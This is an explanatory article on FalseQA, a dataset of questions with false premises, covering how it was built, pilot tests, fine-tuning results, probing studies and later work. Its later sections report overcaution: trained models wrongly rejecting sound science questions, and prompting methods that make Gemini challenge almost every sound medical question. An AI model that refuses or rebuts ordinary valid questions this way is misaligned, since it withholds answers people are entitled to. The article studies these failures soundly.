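# FalseQA: teaching language models to rebut questions with false premises

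## What is FalseQA, and what was it built to test?

FalseQA is a dataset of 2,365 English questions that each rest on a false assumption, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Each question comes with a short explanation of the error and a slightly altered version that has an answer. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) created it in *Won't Get Fooled Again* to study why language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue it) tended to answer such questions as asked, when almost anyone would object. They presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto in July 2023.

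The models of that period did well on ordinary questions. One was MACAW, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built on T5, an earlier Google model. In *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, Tafjord and Clark (2021) tested it on 300 questions they had written while trying to break it. It scored 75% overall and 93% on the 70 general knowledge questions. Nine of the 300 were trick questions that presupposed something untrue. MACAW got one of these right, replying "no year" when asked what year Tom Hanks landed on the moon. It got the other eight wrong. For example, it said that Mark Zuckerberg founded Google at age 17 and that a cow that died yesterday would be alive again "in a few days". GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, and the two other models in the comparison got all nine wrong.

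The question about the sun comes from a blog post, Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but it also said that the sun has one eye and Lacker's foot has two. To stump the model, Lacker suggested asking "questions that no normal human would ever talk about". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported the same problem in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human judgements of its answers. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. These examples were hand-picked, and nine questions are too few to estimate a failure rate or train a model, so Hu and colleagues set out to write a couple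 of thousand.

### Premises and fact triples

A premise is something a question takes for granted. Linguists call it a presupposition. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I love my hedgehog", which is out of place unless the speaker owns a hedgehog. The question in the paper's title also assumes that a linguist invented the lightbulb, and answering with any name accepts that assumption. When Kim and colleagues tried the question on Google's search engine in January 2021, it returned Thomas Edison.

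Hu and colleagues define false-premise questions using triples. A triple states one fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (sun, has property, eye). A question asks for the missing part of a triple. "How many eyes does the sun have?" asks for the last item in (T, quantity, ?), where T is itself the triple (sun, has property, eye). T is complete, and it must be true before any number makes sense as an answer. They call T the support triple. A false-premise question is one whose support triple is false in the real world. "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise because it asks whether the same triple is true, so "no" is a complete and correct answer.

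Grammatical form does not determine whether a question belongs in FalseQA. "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" is a yes-or-no question, and it belongs because both "yes" and "no" imply that tigers lay eggs. A model should respond with a rebuttal, explaining that the premise is false and why, instead of answering the question as asked.

The definition fits conditional questions less well. One item in the dataset reads "If foxes live in the sea, how often do they come ashore?" An if-clause supposes something without asserting it, so a person could reasonably accept the supposition and answer. Hu and colleagues still count this as a false-premise question.

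### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Hu and colleagues proposed that the models of the time already held enough knowledge to deal with a large portion of questions with false premises, but that this knowledge was not "activated". On this account, a model may have learned that stars have no eyes and still answer that the sun has one. They attributed the failure to the rarity of absurd premises in natural text. A model trained on such text would have seen many "how many" questions answered with a number and very few answered with an objection.

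Ouyang and colleagues had already suspected something similar about fine-tuning, a later stage in which a trained model is trained further on a small set of examples. Few prompts in their training set assumed anything false, and they thought their models generalised badly to prompts that did. They expected that deliberately collecting such prompts would greatly reduce the problem.

A few hundred training examples about tigers and Edison cannot teach a model the facts it needs for questions about clocks and spiders, but they might teach it to check a question's premise against facts it has already learned. If so few examples lead a model to rebut false premises on new topics, ignorance was probably not the main problem. Hu and colleagues reported useful gains from as few as 256 pairs of questions. However, a model could also improve by learning to spot trick questions from some superficial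 sign, without using any facts about the world, and much of the dataset's design is an attempt to remove such signs.

### How the annotators worked

Hu and colleagues began by thinking up 29 false-premise questions themselves, among them "What color are people's feathers?" and "How do pupils go to school with their wives?" They sorted these by what was wrong with the premise, which gave eight error types, and by the kind of answer the question sought, which gave six formats. They did not regard either list as exhaustive, and they added an "other" option to each. The error types ended up with these shares of the finished dataset:

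| Error type | What is wrong | Share | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The thing lacks the property | 23.2% | How long has the Sun been transparent? |
| Action | The thing cannot do this | 19.7% | How far can a fish walk on the street? |
| Scope | The fact does not hold in this setting | 19.6% | What causes Oda Nobunaga's death in the Odyssey? |
| Entity | The thing cannot exist | 11.3% | What's the most common color of human's wings? |
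| Event | It never happened | 8.3% | When did Zuckerberg start Google? |
| Logic | The statements conflict | 6.7% | How to sit down while walking? |
| Causality | The cause does not have this effect | 5.6% | Why the more water you drink, the more thirsty you are? |
| Index | The list is not that long | 4.6% | What is the 50th largest province in China? |

By format, 29.6% of the questions need a descriptive answer, 28.1% need a fact, 12.3% need a list, 10.7% offer a choice between candidates, 9.0% contain a conditional clause and 8.5% need a yes or no. Hu and colleagues had asked for at least 5% in every error type and at least 10% in every format, with nothing above 30%. Index errors narrowly missed their minimum, and conditional and yes-or-no questions also missed theirs. If the index errors are spread evenly, the test set contains only about 32 of them, so a score for that category alone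 is rough.

Twenty annotators then wrote the questions. Inventing absurdities on demand is hard, so the annotators received source words as prompts, each with a short sentence about it. The words came from *GenericsKB* (2020), a collection of general statements about categories of things, such as "Tigers are striped." Annotators could skip a word or write a question that didn't use it. They had to write syntactically correct questions with obviously false premises and assign each question to its categories.

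One annotator drew the word "software" and wrote "List a software that is developed by Edison." The annotator then changed as little as possible to make the premise true, producing what Hu and colleagues call a true-premise question: "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates." Finally, the annotator answered the true-premise question with "Windows xp" and the false-premise question with "Edison was a physics inventor, not a computer scientist." The second answer had to explain the error, so a bare denial such as "Edison did not develop any software" would not have been enough.

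The finished dataset contains 2,365 such pairs, or 4,730 questions, which is the figure given in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), a later study that reused the dataset. Hu and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into 1,187 for training, 491 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 687 for testing. Each false-premise question has one reference explanation in the training and validation sets and two in the test set, so that a model's explanation can resemble either.

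### Why the questions come in pairs

If the dataset had combined the annotators' trick questions with ordinary questions from a search engine, a model could have told the two apart by style. People who write nonsense on request fall into habits, such as overusing "How many" or writing awkward grammar, and either habit would have been enough to identify the trick questions. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that correlates with the right label in the data but has nothing to do with the task.

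In a minimal pair, both questions come from the same writer and share a topic and most of their words. "List a software that is developed by" appears under both labels, so a model has to use knowledge about Edison and Gates to tell the questions apart. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) had argued for similar tests, in which experts make small edits that change the correct label and check whether the model's answer also changes. An adversarial example is nearly the reverse, because the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one.

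Length barely distinguishes false-premise questions from true-premise ones. False-premise questions average 10.6 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and true-premise questions 10.4. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026; a different Hu) tested how well length alone separates the two classes in 687 of the pairs, after light cleaning, and reported a score of 0.526, where 0.5 is chance.

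Other cues may survive because some of the edits are far from minimal. "What was the place where the tennis match was launched in the 1200s?" became a question about where the French Open was held in 2021, which changes the event and the date and also corrects the English. Because the split is random, the same annotators very probably wrote questions on both sides of it, so a writing habit that survived the editing could help a model in testing as well as in training. The contrast-sets paper kept its edited examples out of training for a related reason, which was that they could give a model new and artificially simple ways to tell the classes apart. FalseQA does train on its pairs. The pairs make shortcuts harder, but a good test score does not quite prove that the model used its knowledge.

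### Invented questions and real ones

Hu and colleagues gave two reasons for writing questions instead of collecting them. The first was that false premises are rare in natural text, so finding them would be laborious. The second was that real people who ask questions with false premises usually believe those premises, which makes the errors hard for others to see as well. Such questions would not suit the hypothesis, because showing that a model fails to use its knowledge requires premises that surely contradict that knowledge.

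People rarely write questions whose premises are as plainly absurd as the sun having eyes, and the hypothesis depends only on that kind being rare. Sincere mistakes are fairly common. Kim and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, and found 30 with a presupposition that the accompanying Wikipedia page could not verify. One person had asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, although Mars is not a publicly traded company. Because the sample included only questions with words like "who" and "what", they estimated the share among all unanswerable questions at about 21%. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found false presuppositions in about a quarter of the Reddit questions they studied.

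This design makes the questions less realistic. Someone who asks for the stock symbol of the company Mars has a false belief, and a made-up symbol would do them some harm, whereas someone who asks about the sun's eyes is joking or testing the model. A model could rebut every question in FalseQA and still accept the false premise about Mars, because catching that error takes business knowledge it may not have. Hu and colleagues also made rebuttal the only expected response, though they acknowledged that a more creative reply, such as a rhetorical question, would sometimes be acceptable.

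### Errors in the data

The paper's own examples contain a few errors, as might be expected in a hand-written dataset of this size. The explanation for the tennis question is that modern tennis did not exist in the 12th century, but the question was about the 1200s, which is the 13th century. For "Is a spider's shell helpful to its breath?", one of the reference explanations is "A spider has no shell", a bare denial that the instructions ruled out. A more serious problem is that the paper gives "Why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen?" as an example of a false-premise question. Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, along with carbon, so a model that explained the chemistry would lose a point for a reasonable answer.

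Du and Hu found the question "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" labeled both as a false-premise question and as a sound one. They reworded the sound copy and fixed missing question marks, stray spaces and inconsistent quotation marks. One contradictory item among 1,374 questions cannot noticeably change a score. But their cleaning was mechanical and would not have caught a doubtful premise like the one about carbon dioxide.

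FalseQA also has no stated licence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models decline to answer when a question has no good answer, includes FalseQA and lists its licence as "Not specified". As a precaution, Du and Hu left the questions out of their own release and supplied a script that downloads and cleans the original files.

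## Do models know a premise is false when they answer as if it were true?

Hu and colleagues based their claim about unused knowledge on a small pilot experiment. They gave a model a false-premise question and then, in a separate prompt, asked it about the premise directly. If the model answers the direct question correctly but still answers the first one as if its premise were true, it has the relevant fact but didn't use it.

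The researchers tested five models, none of them trained on FalseQA. Four had about 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. These were BLOOM, from an international research collaboration; Meta's OPT; AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1; and the InstructGPT version of GPT-3. The fifth, MACAW, had 11 billion parameters.

### Tigers' eggs and Edison's software

One question was "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" OPT, GPT-3 and MACAW answered yes, BLOOM answered that they were smaller, and Jurassic-1 answered that they were the same size. Hu and colleagues then asked "Do tigers lay eggs?" OPT answered no and added that tigers are mammals, Jurassic-1 answered that tigers give birth to live young, and BLOOM and GPT-3 also denied that tigers lay eggs. These four models had compared the eggs' sizes even though they could answer correctly that tigers don't lay eggs.

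MACAW also answered "Yes" when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues write that all the models in their main table answered the direct questions correctly, but the table shows this mistake. The mistake is awkward because MACAW is the model they later trained most successfully. After that training, it denied that tigers lay eggs in both answers. The model may have stored the fact all along without the direct question eliciting it, or the training may have made it more likely to deny things.

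The paper prints five such cases, two in the main text and three in an appendix:

| False-premise question | Direct question | Rebuttals | Correct direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs? | Do tigers lay eggs? | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Which Chinese classic do you like best, Faustus or Hamlet? | Are the two works Chinese classics? (reworded) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
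| Why there is just one season in China? | How many seasons does China have? | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Where was the tennis match launched in the 1200s? (shortened) | In which year was the tennis invented? | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| List a software that is developed by Edison. | Did Edison develop any software? | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The models rebutted the premise in none of their 25 replies to the false-premise questions, but about 21 of their 25 direct answers were right. That count includes MACAW's answer that tennis was invented in 1887, a few years later than the other models' dates, because any 19th-century date rules out a match in the 1200s.

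The Edison question produced most of the errors. BLOOM, OPT and Jurassic-1 all answered that Edison had developed software, and Jurassic-1 credited him with "several pieces". Wrong information about Edison is enough to explain why these three models failed. The appendix describes the results more cautiously than the main text, stating that the models judged the premises successfully "in most cases".

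### What five questions can show

A clear case in the pilot shows that models can accept false premises for reasons other than ignorance. GPT-3 said that China has only one season "because of its geographical location", but named all four when asked how many seasons China has.

The 25 replies cannot show how often the failure happens, because they come from only five questions and one unusual question can shift the total a lot. OPT and GPT-3 ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, so a second run might have produced different replies. The tennis question is also doubtful. People in medieval France played an ancestor of the game, so it was not absurd for three models to place the match in France or Paris.

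Three of the five direct questions are yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is "no". Hu and colleagues included no comparison question whose answer is "yes", such as "Do chickens lay eggs?", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have looked well informed. The other two questions, about seasons and tennis, avoid this problem because they ask for a number or a date, and all five models got both right.

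Hu and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of questions and read the answers by hand to better estimate how rarely untrained models object. MACAW-11B rebutted 8.7% of the false-premise questions, and OPT-2.7B, a much smaller version of OPT, rebutted 5.0%. MACAW's precision (the share of rebutted questions that really had a false premise) was 91.5%. OPT-2.7B's was 54.5%, so it objected to sound questions almost as often as to false-premise ones.

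These rates confirm that rebuttals were rare, but Hu and colleagues did not ask the models directly about the premises of those 100 questions, so the rates don't show whether a model lacked the relevant fact or had it and failed to use it. In the abstract, they write that the models "already possess the knowledge required to rebut such questions". They are more careful in the limitations section, where they say they did not investigate whether some failures came from missing knowledge, because it is hard to probe what models "truly know". They relied instead on the gains from training, which are only indirect evidence of what the models knew.

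### A larger test in Italian

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran a similar comparison on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. They paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and presented the falsehood in five ways, all in Italian. One presupposed it, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four stated or suggested it openly, for example by citing an invented source or claiming that everyone agrees, and then asked for the truth.

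Minerva answered as if the false premise were true for 18 of the 25 facts. With the other four framings, it got between one and four facts wrong. It answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly, so the question format alone does not explain the errors. For most of these facts, the model could therefore state the truth when prompted for it, but still answered as if the falsehood were true when a question presupposed it.

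The question usually changed between framings along with the way the falsehood was asserted, although Davide and Collovà write that only the latter changed. For example, the presupposed version asks about London's population, while the others ask for the capital, so the experiment can't show which change made the results worse. This matters little for FalseQA, whose questions also presuppose one thing and ask about another. A few of the Italian items are also less clearly false. "Who composed Mozart's Ninth Symphony?" is meant to have a false premise because the famous Ninth is Beethoven's, but Mozart did write a symphony with that number.

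The study tests one modestly sized model and creates its false premises by replacing one familiar name with another. Within those limits, it supports Hu and colleagues' claim better than their own pilot does, because it uses five times as many facts and includes a control for true premises.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can study what a model knows by asking it questions, but they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the prompt from these numbers. If a probe can distinguish impossible questions from sound ones before the model starts to answer, its activations encode some difference between them.

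Du and Hu looked for such a signal in questions that break a formal rule, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or the result of a line of Python code that can only produce an error. They matched each impossible question with an answerable one on the same operation and tested 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of question.

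They measured the separation with AUC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen impossible question above a randomly chosen answerable one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The average across models and subjects was 0.939, yet models still gave answers such as "0" for the cotangent.

The models made some use of this signal. Du and Hu examined replies to impossible questions in detail for eight combinations of model and subject, and 184 of the 386 replies, nearly half, acknowledged the problem. The models almost never refused outright in words like "I cannot answer". Du and Hu also found that the signal pointed in a very different direction from the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. They concluded that the models recognise impossibility but that this recognition does not reliably reach the part of the process that produces a refusal.

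To test whether the signal could affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the models were writing. In Mistral-7B, strengthening it raised the share of answerable questions that the model treated as invalid by 33 to 35 percentage points more than a random change of the same size did. Weakening it removed many of the model's correct objections. The effect was less consistent in the other three models, and in one of them the method failed entirely for mathematics.

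Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, reported something similar in five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They gave the models mathematics problems with missing or unrealistic conditions and told them to reply "I don't know" to anything unsolvable. On a test set of these problems, the models did so between 17% and 54% of the time. When the researchers interrupted the working in cases where the models had failed to do this and asked for an immediate answer, the models often replied "I don't know". They could often explain the flaw as well, but the request for an explanation stated that the problem was unanswerable, so that result is weaker evidence that they had already recognised it.

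These results concern formal rules, such as those of arithmetic, which a question about a tiger's eggs doesn't break. On FalseQA, Du and Hu tested only whether their signal could detect the false-premise questions. They applied the direction they had found with mathematics questions to FalseQA in eight models, without retraining it. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across the models. An AUC of 0.59 is little better than guessing, while 0.90 means that the signal ranks a false-premise question above a true-premise one nine times out of ten.

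The high scores suggest that some models detect something wrong with a FalseQA question. The scores do not show that a model has identified the false fact, because the signal might come from an odd combination of words, such as "tigers" with "eggs". Du and Hu did not test whether strengthening the signal would produce rebuttals on FalseQA, and they treat the dataset as marking the limits of their findings.

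The Minerva study is another reason for caution. Davide and Collovà trained a probe that detected with 77% accuracy whether a prompt contained a falsehood. They removed the probe's direction from the model's activations in 25 cases where the model had answered falsely although the correct word was detectable inside the model. This corrected none of the 25 answers, while removing the direction linked to the false word itself, such as "London", corrected 11 and made three worse.

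Davide and Collovà took this as proof that a signal can be readable without controlling what the model writes. The general point is sound, but this experiment is a weak test of it, because removing a signal that marks a premise as false is unlikely to make a model object to the premise. Strengthening the signal, as Du and Hu did, would have been a fairer test. Davide and Collovà also removed the signal in later layers of the model, where the probe's accuracy had dropped to about 61%.

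### Premises that people really get wrong

The evidence looks different for false premises that people sincerely believed, such as those in *CREPE*'s collection of Reddit questions. *CREPE* reports that adapted question-answering systems could identify a question's presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge whether they were true. It attributes this largely to the difficulty of finding relevant evidence in a large collection of text. If so, these systems lacked information, which is the explanation that Hu and colleagues rejected for their own questions.

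Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters on 500 sound questions and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE. He asked each model directly whether each question rested on a false premise. Four models had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth had an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than chance. The models mostly called the questions sound. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave sound questions an average 93% probability of being sound and gave false-premise questions 84%.

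Telling the models to look for false premises did not help much. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B objected to none of the 120 false-premise questions in a follow-up test. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption, it objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of the sound questions. It invented errors, claiming for instance that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false-premise questions and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not indicate which premises were false.

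Wagner did find that the models had some knowledge they didn't use in their answers. Probes of their activations scored between 0.69 and 0.78, better than the models' own answers and the 0.59 that a classifier achieved from the words of the question alone. He then used a probe to decide which questions Llama should check for false assumptions. Llama then objected to 42% of the false-premise questions and 14% of the sound ones. The two groups were equal in size, so 75% of its objections were correct, up from about 56%, but it missed more of the false premises than before. The probe scores are still well below the 0.939 that Du and Hu reported for mathematics and code.

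Wagner's question is also harder than the ones in the pilot. "Do tigers lay eggs?" states the premise, but to judge whether a question rests on a mistake, the model must first find the premise. Some of the models might have judged the CREPE premises correctly if he had stated them separately. But CREPE's creators had difficulty judging presuppositions even after identifying them, which suggests that stating the premises would not have closed the whole gap.

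### Which premises the claim covers

Hu and colleagues' claim is well supported for facts that a model can state when asked, such as the number of seasons in China or the capital of France, and for formal rules in mathematics and code, where the internal signal is strong and changing it can change the model's behaviour. It has much less support for the mistaken beliefs behind real questions, because the models in Wagner's study had trouble recognising those errors even when asked about them.

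Most of FalseQA's premises are meant to be of the first kind, so the claim that models had enough knowledge for "a large portion" of such questions is plausible. The size of that portion is unknown and must differ between models, as the answers about Edison show. Researchers could measure it by asking a model directly whether each premise in the test set is true, mixing in as many true premises, and counting how often the model fails to rebut a premise it correctly judged false. None of these studies did this on FalseQA.

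## How were models taught to rebut, and what did it cost on ordinary questions?

Hu and colleagues tried four ways of getting models to handle false premises. They trained models to label questions, trained them to label and explain, showed larger models a few examples without training them, and mixed ordinary questions into the training. They repeated most experiments three times with different random choices and reported the averages. Half of the test questions have false premises, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

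### Labelling questions

In the simplest experiment, a model read a question and predicted one word, "true" if the question had a false premise and "false" if it did not. Models trained on all 1,187 pairs ranged in accuracy from 65.1% for OPT-350M, which has 350 million parameters, to 86.6% for MACAW-11B.

Larger models did better within every family. T5, for example, scored 75.4% in its Large version and 84.0% in its 11-billion-parameter version. Hu and colleagues suggested that larger models store more knowledge and also learn the task more easily. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, so it doesn't show whether the smaller models did worse partly because they lacked knowledge.

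The researchers also trained models on 32, 128, 256 and 512 pairs. With 256 pairs, OPT-2.7B, MACAW-3B and MACAW-11B all passed 70%. The paper's introduction extends this result to all models "larger than 1B", but OPT-1.3B only reached 71.2% with the full training set.

Accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of pairs doubled. An early plateau would have fit better with the idea that the models already had the knowledge they needed and required only a few examples to start using it. The later examples may have taught the models what the annotators considered obviously false, or some of the annotators' writing habits.

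Index errors, such as asking for China's 50th largest province, were generally the hardest to detect, while errors of logic and causality were easy. A model can detect a contradiction like sitting down while walking from the question alone, but to catch the index error it needs to know roughly how many provinces China has.

### Adding an explanation

A rebuttal needs an explanation as well as a label, so Hu and colleagues next trained models to respond to false-premise questions with "tricky question" followed by an explanation of the error, and to other questions with "true question" followed by an answer.

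Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts each token of the desired reply. The annotators' explanations average 12 tokens, while the choice between "tricky" and "true" comes down to one word. A model can therefore reduce its loss considerably by learning how explanations are usually phrased, even if it often picks the wrong label. To prevent this, the researchers added a second term, the binary loss, which covers only the label:

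total loss = loss on the whole reply + loss on the label

The two terms have equal weight. MACAW-11B's accuracy improved at every training size:

| Training pairs | Accuracy without binary loss | Accuracy with binary loss | ROUGE-L with binary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 33.8 |
| 256 | 76.2% | 79.2% | 38.4 |
| 1,187 | 83.6% | 87.1% | 42.0 |

With the full training set, the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of sound questions that the model wrongly treated as having a false premise fell from about 24% to 15%. Recall, the share of false-premise questions that the model flagged, fell slightly from 90.7% to 88.8%.

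Hu and colleagues also claimed that learning to explain helps a model learn to label. They based this on the runs with 32 pairs, where models that wrote explanations were more accurate than models that only labelled. However, the explanation runs also adjusted the model more times, which could account for the difference. The labelling runs processed 32 questions at a time and went through the data five times, making 10 adjustments. MACAW-11B's explanation runs processed four questions at a time and went through the data three times, making 48, and OPT-2.7B's made 128.

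The results with 32 pairs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points for MACAW-11B across only three runs. With all 1,187 pairs, there was no real difference between explaining and labelling (87.1%) and labelling alone (86.6%). A fair test would keep the schedule fixed and remove only the explanations.

### Whether the explanations were sound

ROUGE-L scores a reply from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference text, so a wrong reply can still score well. The best score was 42.0, which Hu and colleagues took to mean that the explanations were close to those written by people.

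MACAW-11B correctly labelled "Is a spider's shell helpful to its breath?" as tricky, but its answer, "A spider's shell is not helpful to its breath", still assumes that spiders have shells. The answer gets a ROUGE-L of 40, close to the model's average, because it shares "a", "spider" and "shell", in that order, with the printed reference, "A spider has no shell". The shared words make up three of the reference's five words and three of the answer's ten, if "spider's" counts as two, and ROUGE-L combines these two fractions.

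When asked what material the camera was made of in 1350, the model replied, "The camera obscura was invented in 1839." The camera obscura is centuries older, but the reply scores 92 because it adds only one word to the reference answer. "Foxes live on land" is a good rebuttal to the question about foxes coming ashore, but it scores 29 against its printed reference.

These replies come from ten false-premise questions that the researchers sampled at random. The model labelled nine correctly, but only about six of the nine explanations hold up. The third faulty explanation responded to a question about how long plants take to grow into adult animals, and ended by saying that they can't grow into plants. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the accuracy figures overstate how often the model gave a sound rebuttal.

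Wagner found a similar gap in a newer model. He told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions in Reddit questions from the CREPE dataset. When the model explicitly objected to a false premise, its objection matched the human correction only 53% of the time, according to an automatic comparison that probably missed some valid paraphrases.

### Showing examples in the prompt

In-context learning means putting worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues tried this with OPT-66B, Jurassic-1 and two versions of GPT-3 (001 and 002). Their prompt described the model as "a highly intelligent question answering bot" and told it to write "tricky question" and a reason if a question was nonsense, a trick or had no clear answer, and otherwise to begin with "true question". The prompt then gave zero, two or four pairs of questions from FalseQA, each with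 a rebuttal for the false-premise question and an answer for the sound one, followed by the new question.

| Model | Recall / accuracy, no pairs | Two pairs | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 6.8% / 25.8% | 21.3% / 53.0% | 19.7% / 51.9% |
| Jurassic-1 | 66.2% / 36.5% | 52.8% / 56.9% | 94.7% / 53.1% |
| GPT-3 (001) | 46.9% / 46.1% | 43.6% / 63.9% | 61.9% / 67.6% |
| GPT-3 (002) | 98.5% / 53.2% | 87.9% / 75.2% | 90.6% / 75.8% |

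With no examples, GPT-3 (002) flagged 98.5% of the false-premise questions but got only about 8% of the sound questions right. The second figure follows from its overall accuracy of 53.2%. Because the test set is half false-premise and half sound, overall accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two halves, so the rate for sound questions is 2 × 53.2 − 98.5, or about 8%.

The model may not have called all of the other 92% tricky, because replies that contained neither label probably counted as wrong. That would explain why the other three models scored below 50% with no examples, which is worse than guessing.

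With two pairs of examples, GPT-3 (002) flagged slightly fewer false premises but got about 62% of the sound questions right. The examples mainly helped it recognise questions it should answer normally. By contrast, Jurassic-1 with four pairs flagged 94.7% of false-premise questions but got only about 12% of the sound ones right.

GPT-3 (002) reached 75% accuracy with only two pairs, which can hardly teach a model new facts or reveal the annotators' habits. This result is therefore some of the paper's best evidence that a model could already tell many false premises from true ones. OPT-66B and Jurassic-1 stayed close to guessing, so the evidence does not extend to them. Even GPT-3 (002) did worse than MACAW-11B trained on 256 pairs, despite having about 16 times as many parameters.

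In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained models to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to their answers, depending on whether the original model had answered the same training question correctly. The trained models declined between 87% and 97% of FalseQA's false-premise questions, compared with 2% to 18% after conventional fine-tuning. These rates cover only questions that a model should refuse, so they need to be compared with rates on sound questions. A model that was unsure about everything would have scored 100%. Saying "I am unsure" also doesn't explain what is wrong with the question.

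### Replaying ordinary questions

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model worse at things it did well before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hu and colleagues measured this with ARC-DA, a dataset of school science questions without answer choices. They then tried data replay, training the model on a batch of ARC-DA questions alongside each batch of FalseQA questions.

| MACAW-11B | FalseQA recall | FalseQA accuracy | ARC-DA false alarms | ARC-DA ROUGE-L |
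|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 54.5 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 79.2% | 23.9% | 24.2 |
| 256 pairs with replay | 72.1% | 77.9% | 1.8% | 30.6 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 12.6% | 32.2 |
| 1,187 pairs with replay | 85.6% | 86.7% | 1.4% | 48.6 |

Training on all the pairs made MACAW-11B reject one science question in eight. It also changed the answers to questions that the model still accepted. The ARC-DA score fell by 22 points, and the false alarms account for only roughly 7 of them. The score measures word overlap, so some of this loss may come from a change in phrasing rather than worse answers.

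Replay used only 80 different science questions, each repeated many times. It cut false alarms to 1.4% and recovered about three quarters of the lost answer quality. On FalseQA, recall fell by about three points and accuracy barely fell. With 256 pairs and 20 science questions, replay cut false alarms almost as well, but recall fell by nine points and answer quality recovered much less. Results were similar for OPT-2.7B with the full training set, where false alarms fell from 33.2% to 3.5%.

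The replayed questions came from the same dataset as the questions used to measure false alarms. The model may have learned that questions in the style of a science exam are safe to answer, which would not help with questions about history or cooking. The 1.4% figure is probably too low for ordinary questions in general.

### What the final model got wrong

The paper's introduction says that the final model "discriminates 86.7% FPQs", where FPQs are false-premise questions. That figure is its accuracy on both kinds of question, while its recall is 85.6%. On the 687 test pairs, the averages work out roughly as follows:

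| | Flagged as tricky | Treated as sound |
|---|---|---|
| 687 false-premise questions | 588 | 99 |
| 687 sound questions | 84 | 603 |

The model wrongly flagged about 12% of FalseQA's sound questions, nearly nine times its rate on ARC-DA. These questions are unusually easy to mistake for absurd ones because they are small edits of them. The false-alarm rate on everyday questions probably lies between the two figures.

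Hu and colleagues listed six ARC-DA questions that the model rejected in all three runs and argued that a person might reasonably reject them too. This is hard to accept, because one of the questions was which planet is fourth from the Sun. The model's explanation was "The fourth planet from the Sun is the Moon." The premise is sound and the answer is Mars, so the model's rebuttal was wrong.

The other five are also reasonable school questions. One is why carnivores depend on plants. They eat animals that eat plants, but the model replied that carnivores don't depend on plants. The model also rejected a question about why volcanoes are considered constructive. A science teacher would use the word to mean that volcanoes build new land, but the researchers defended the rejection on the grounds that people generally think of volcanoes as destructive.

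When asked how sprouting plants exhibit positive gravitropism, the downward growth of roots, the model replied, "Plants are not animals, they are not able to gravitropise." The annotators often explained false premises this way, for example by saying that a clock has no ears because it is not an animal. The model seems to have copied this form of explanation without having the relevant fact.

### Rejecting true premises

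False alarms are also a problem for much newer models. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of around 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each with both false-premise and ordinary questions. They left out FalseQA because it does not state each question's premise separately.

Researchers compared plain prompting with several methods for catching false premises. Some prompts told the model to look for errors, while longer procedures involved listing a question's premises, checking each one and then writing an answer. Gemini graded the replies from 1 to 5. A reply to a false-premise question earned a 5 if it explained the error clearly and correctly, and a reply to a sound question earned a 5 if it answered normally without challenging the question.

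In almost every setting, methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on sound ones. On Cancer-Myth, a dataset of patients' questions about cancer, Gemini with a plain prompt got the top grade on 29% of false-premise questions and 100% of sound ones. When Gemini first had to decide whether a question contained a false premise, the figures were 92% and 5%.

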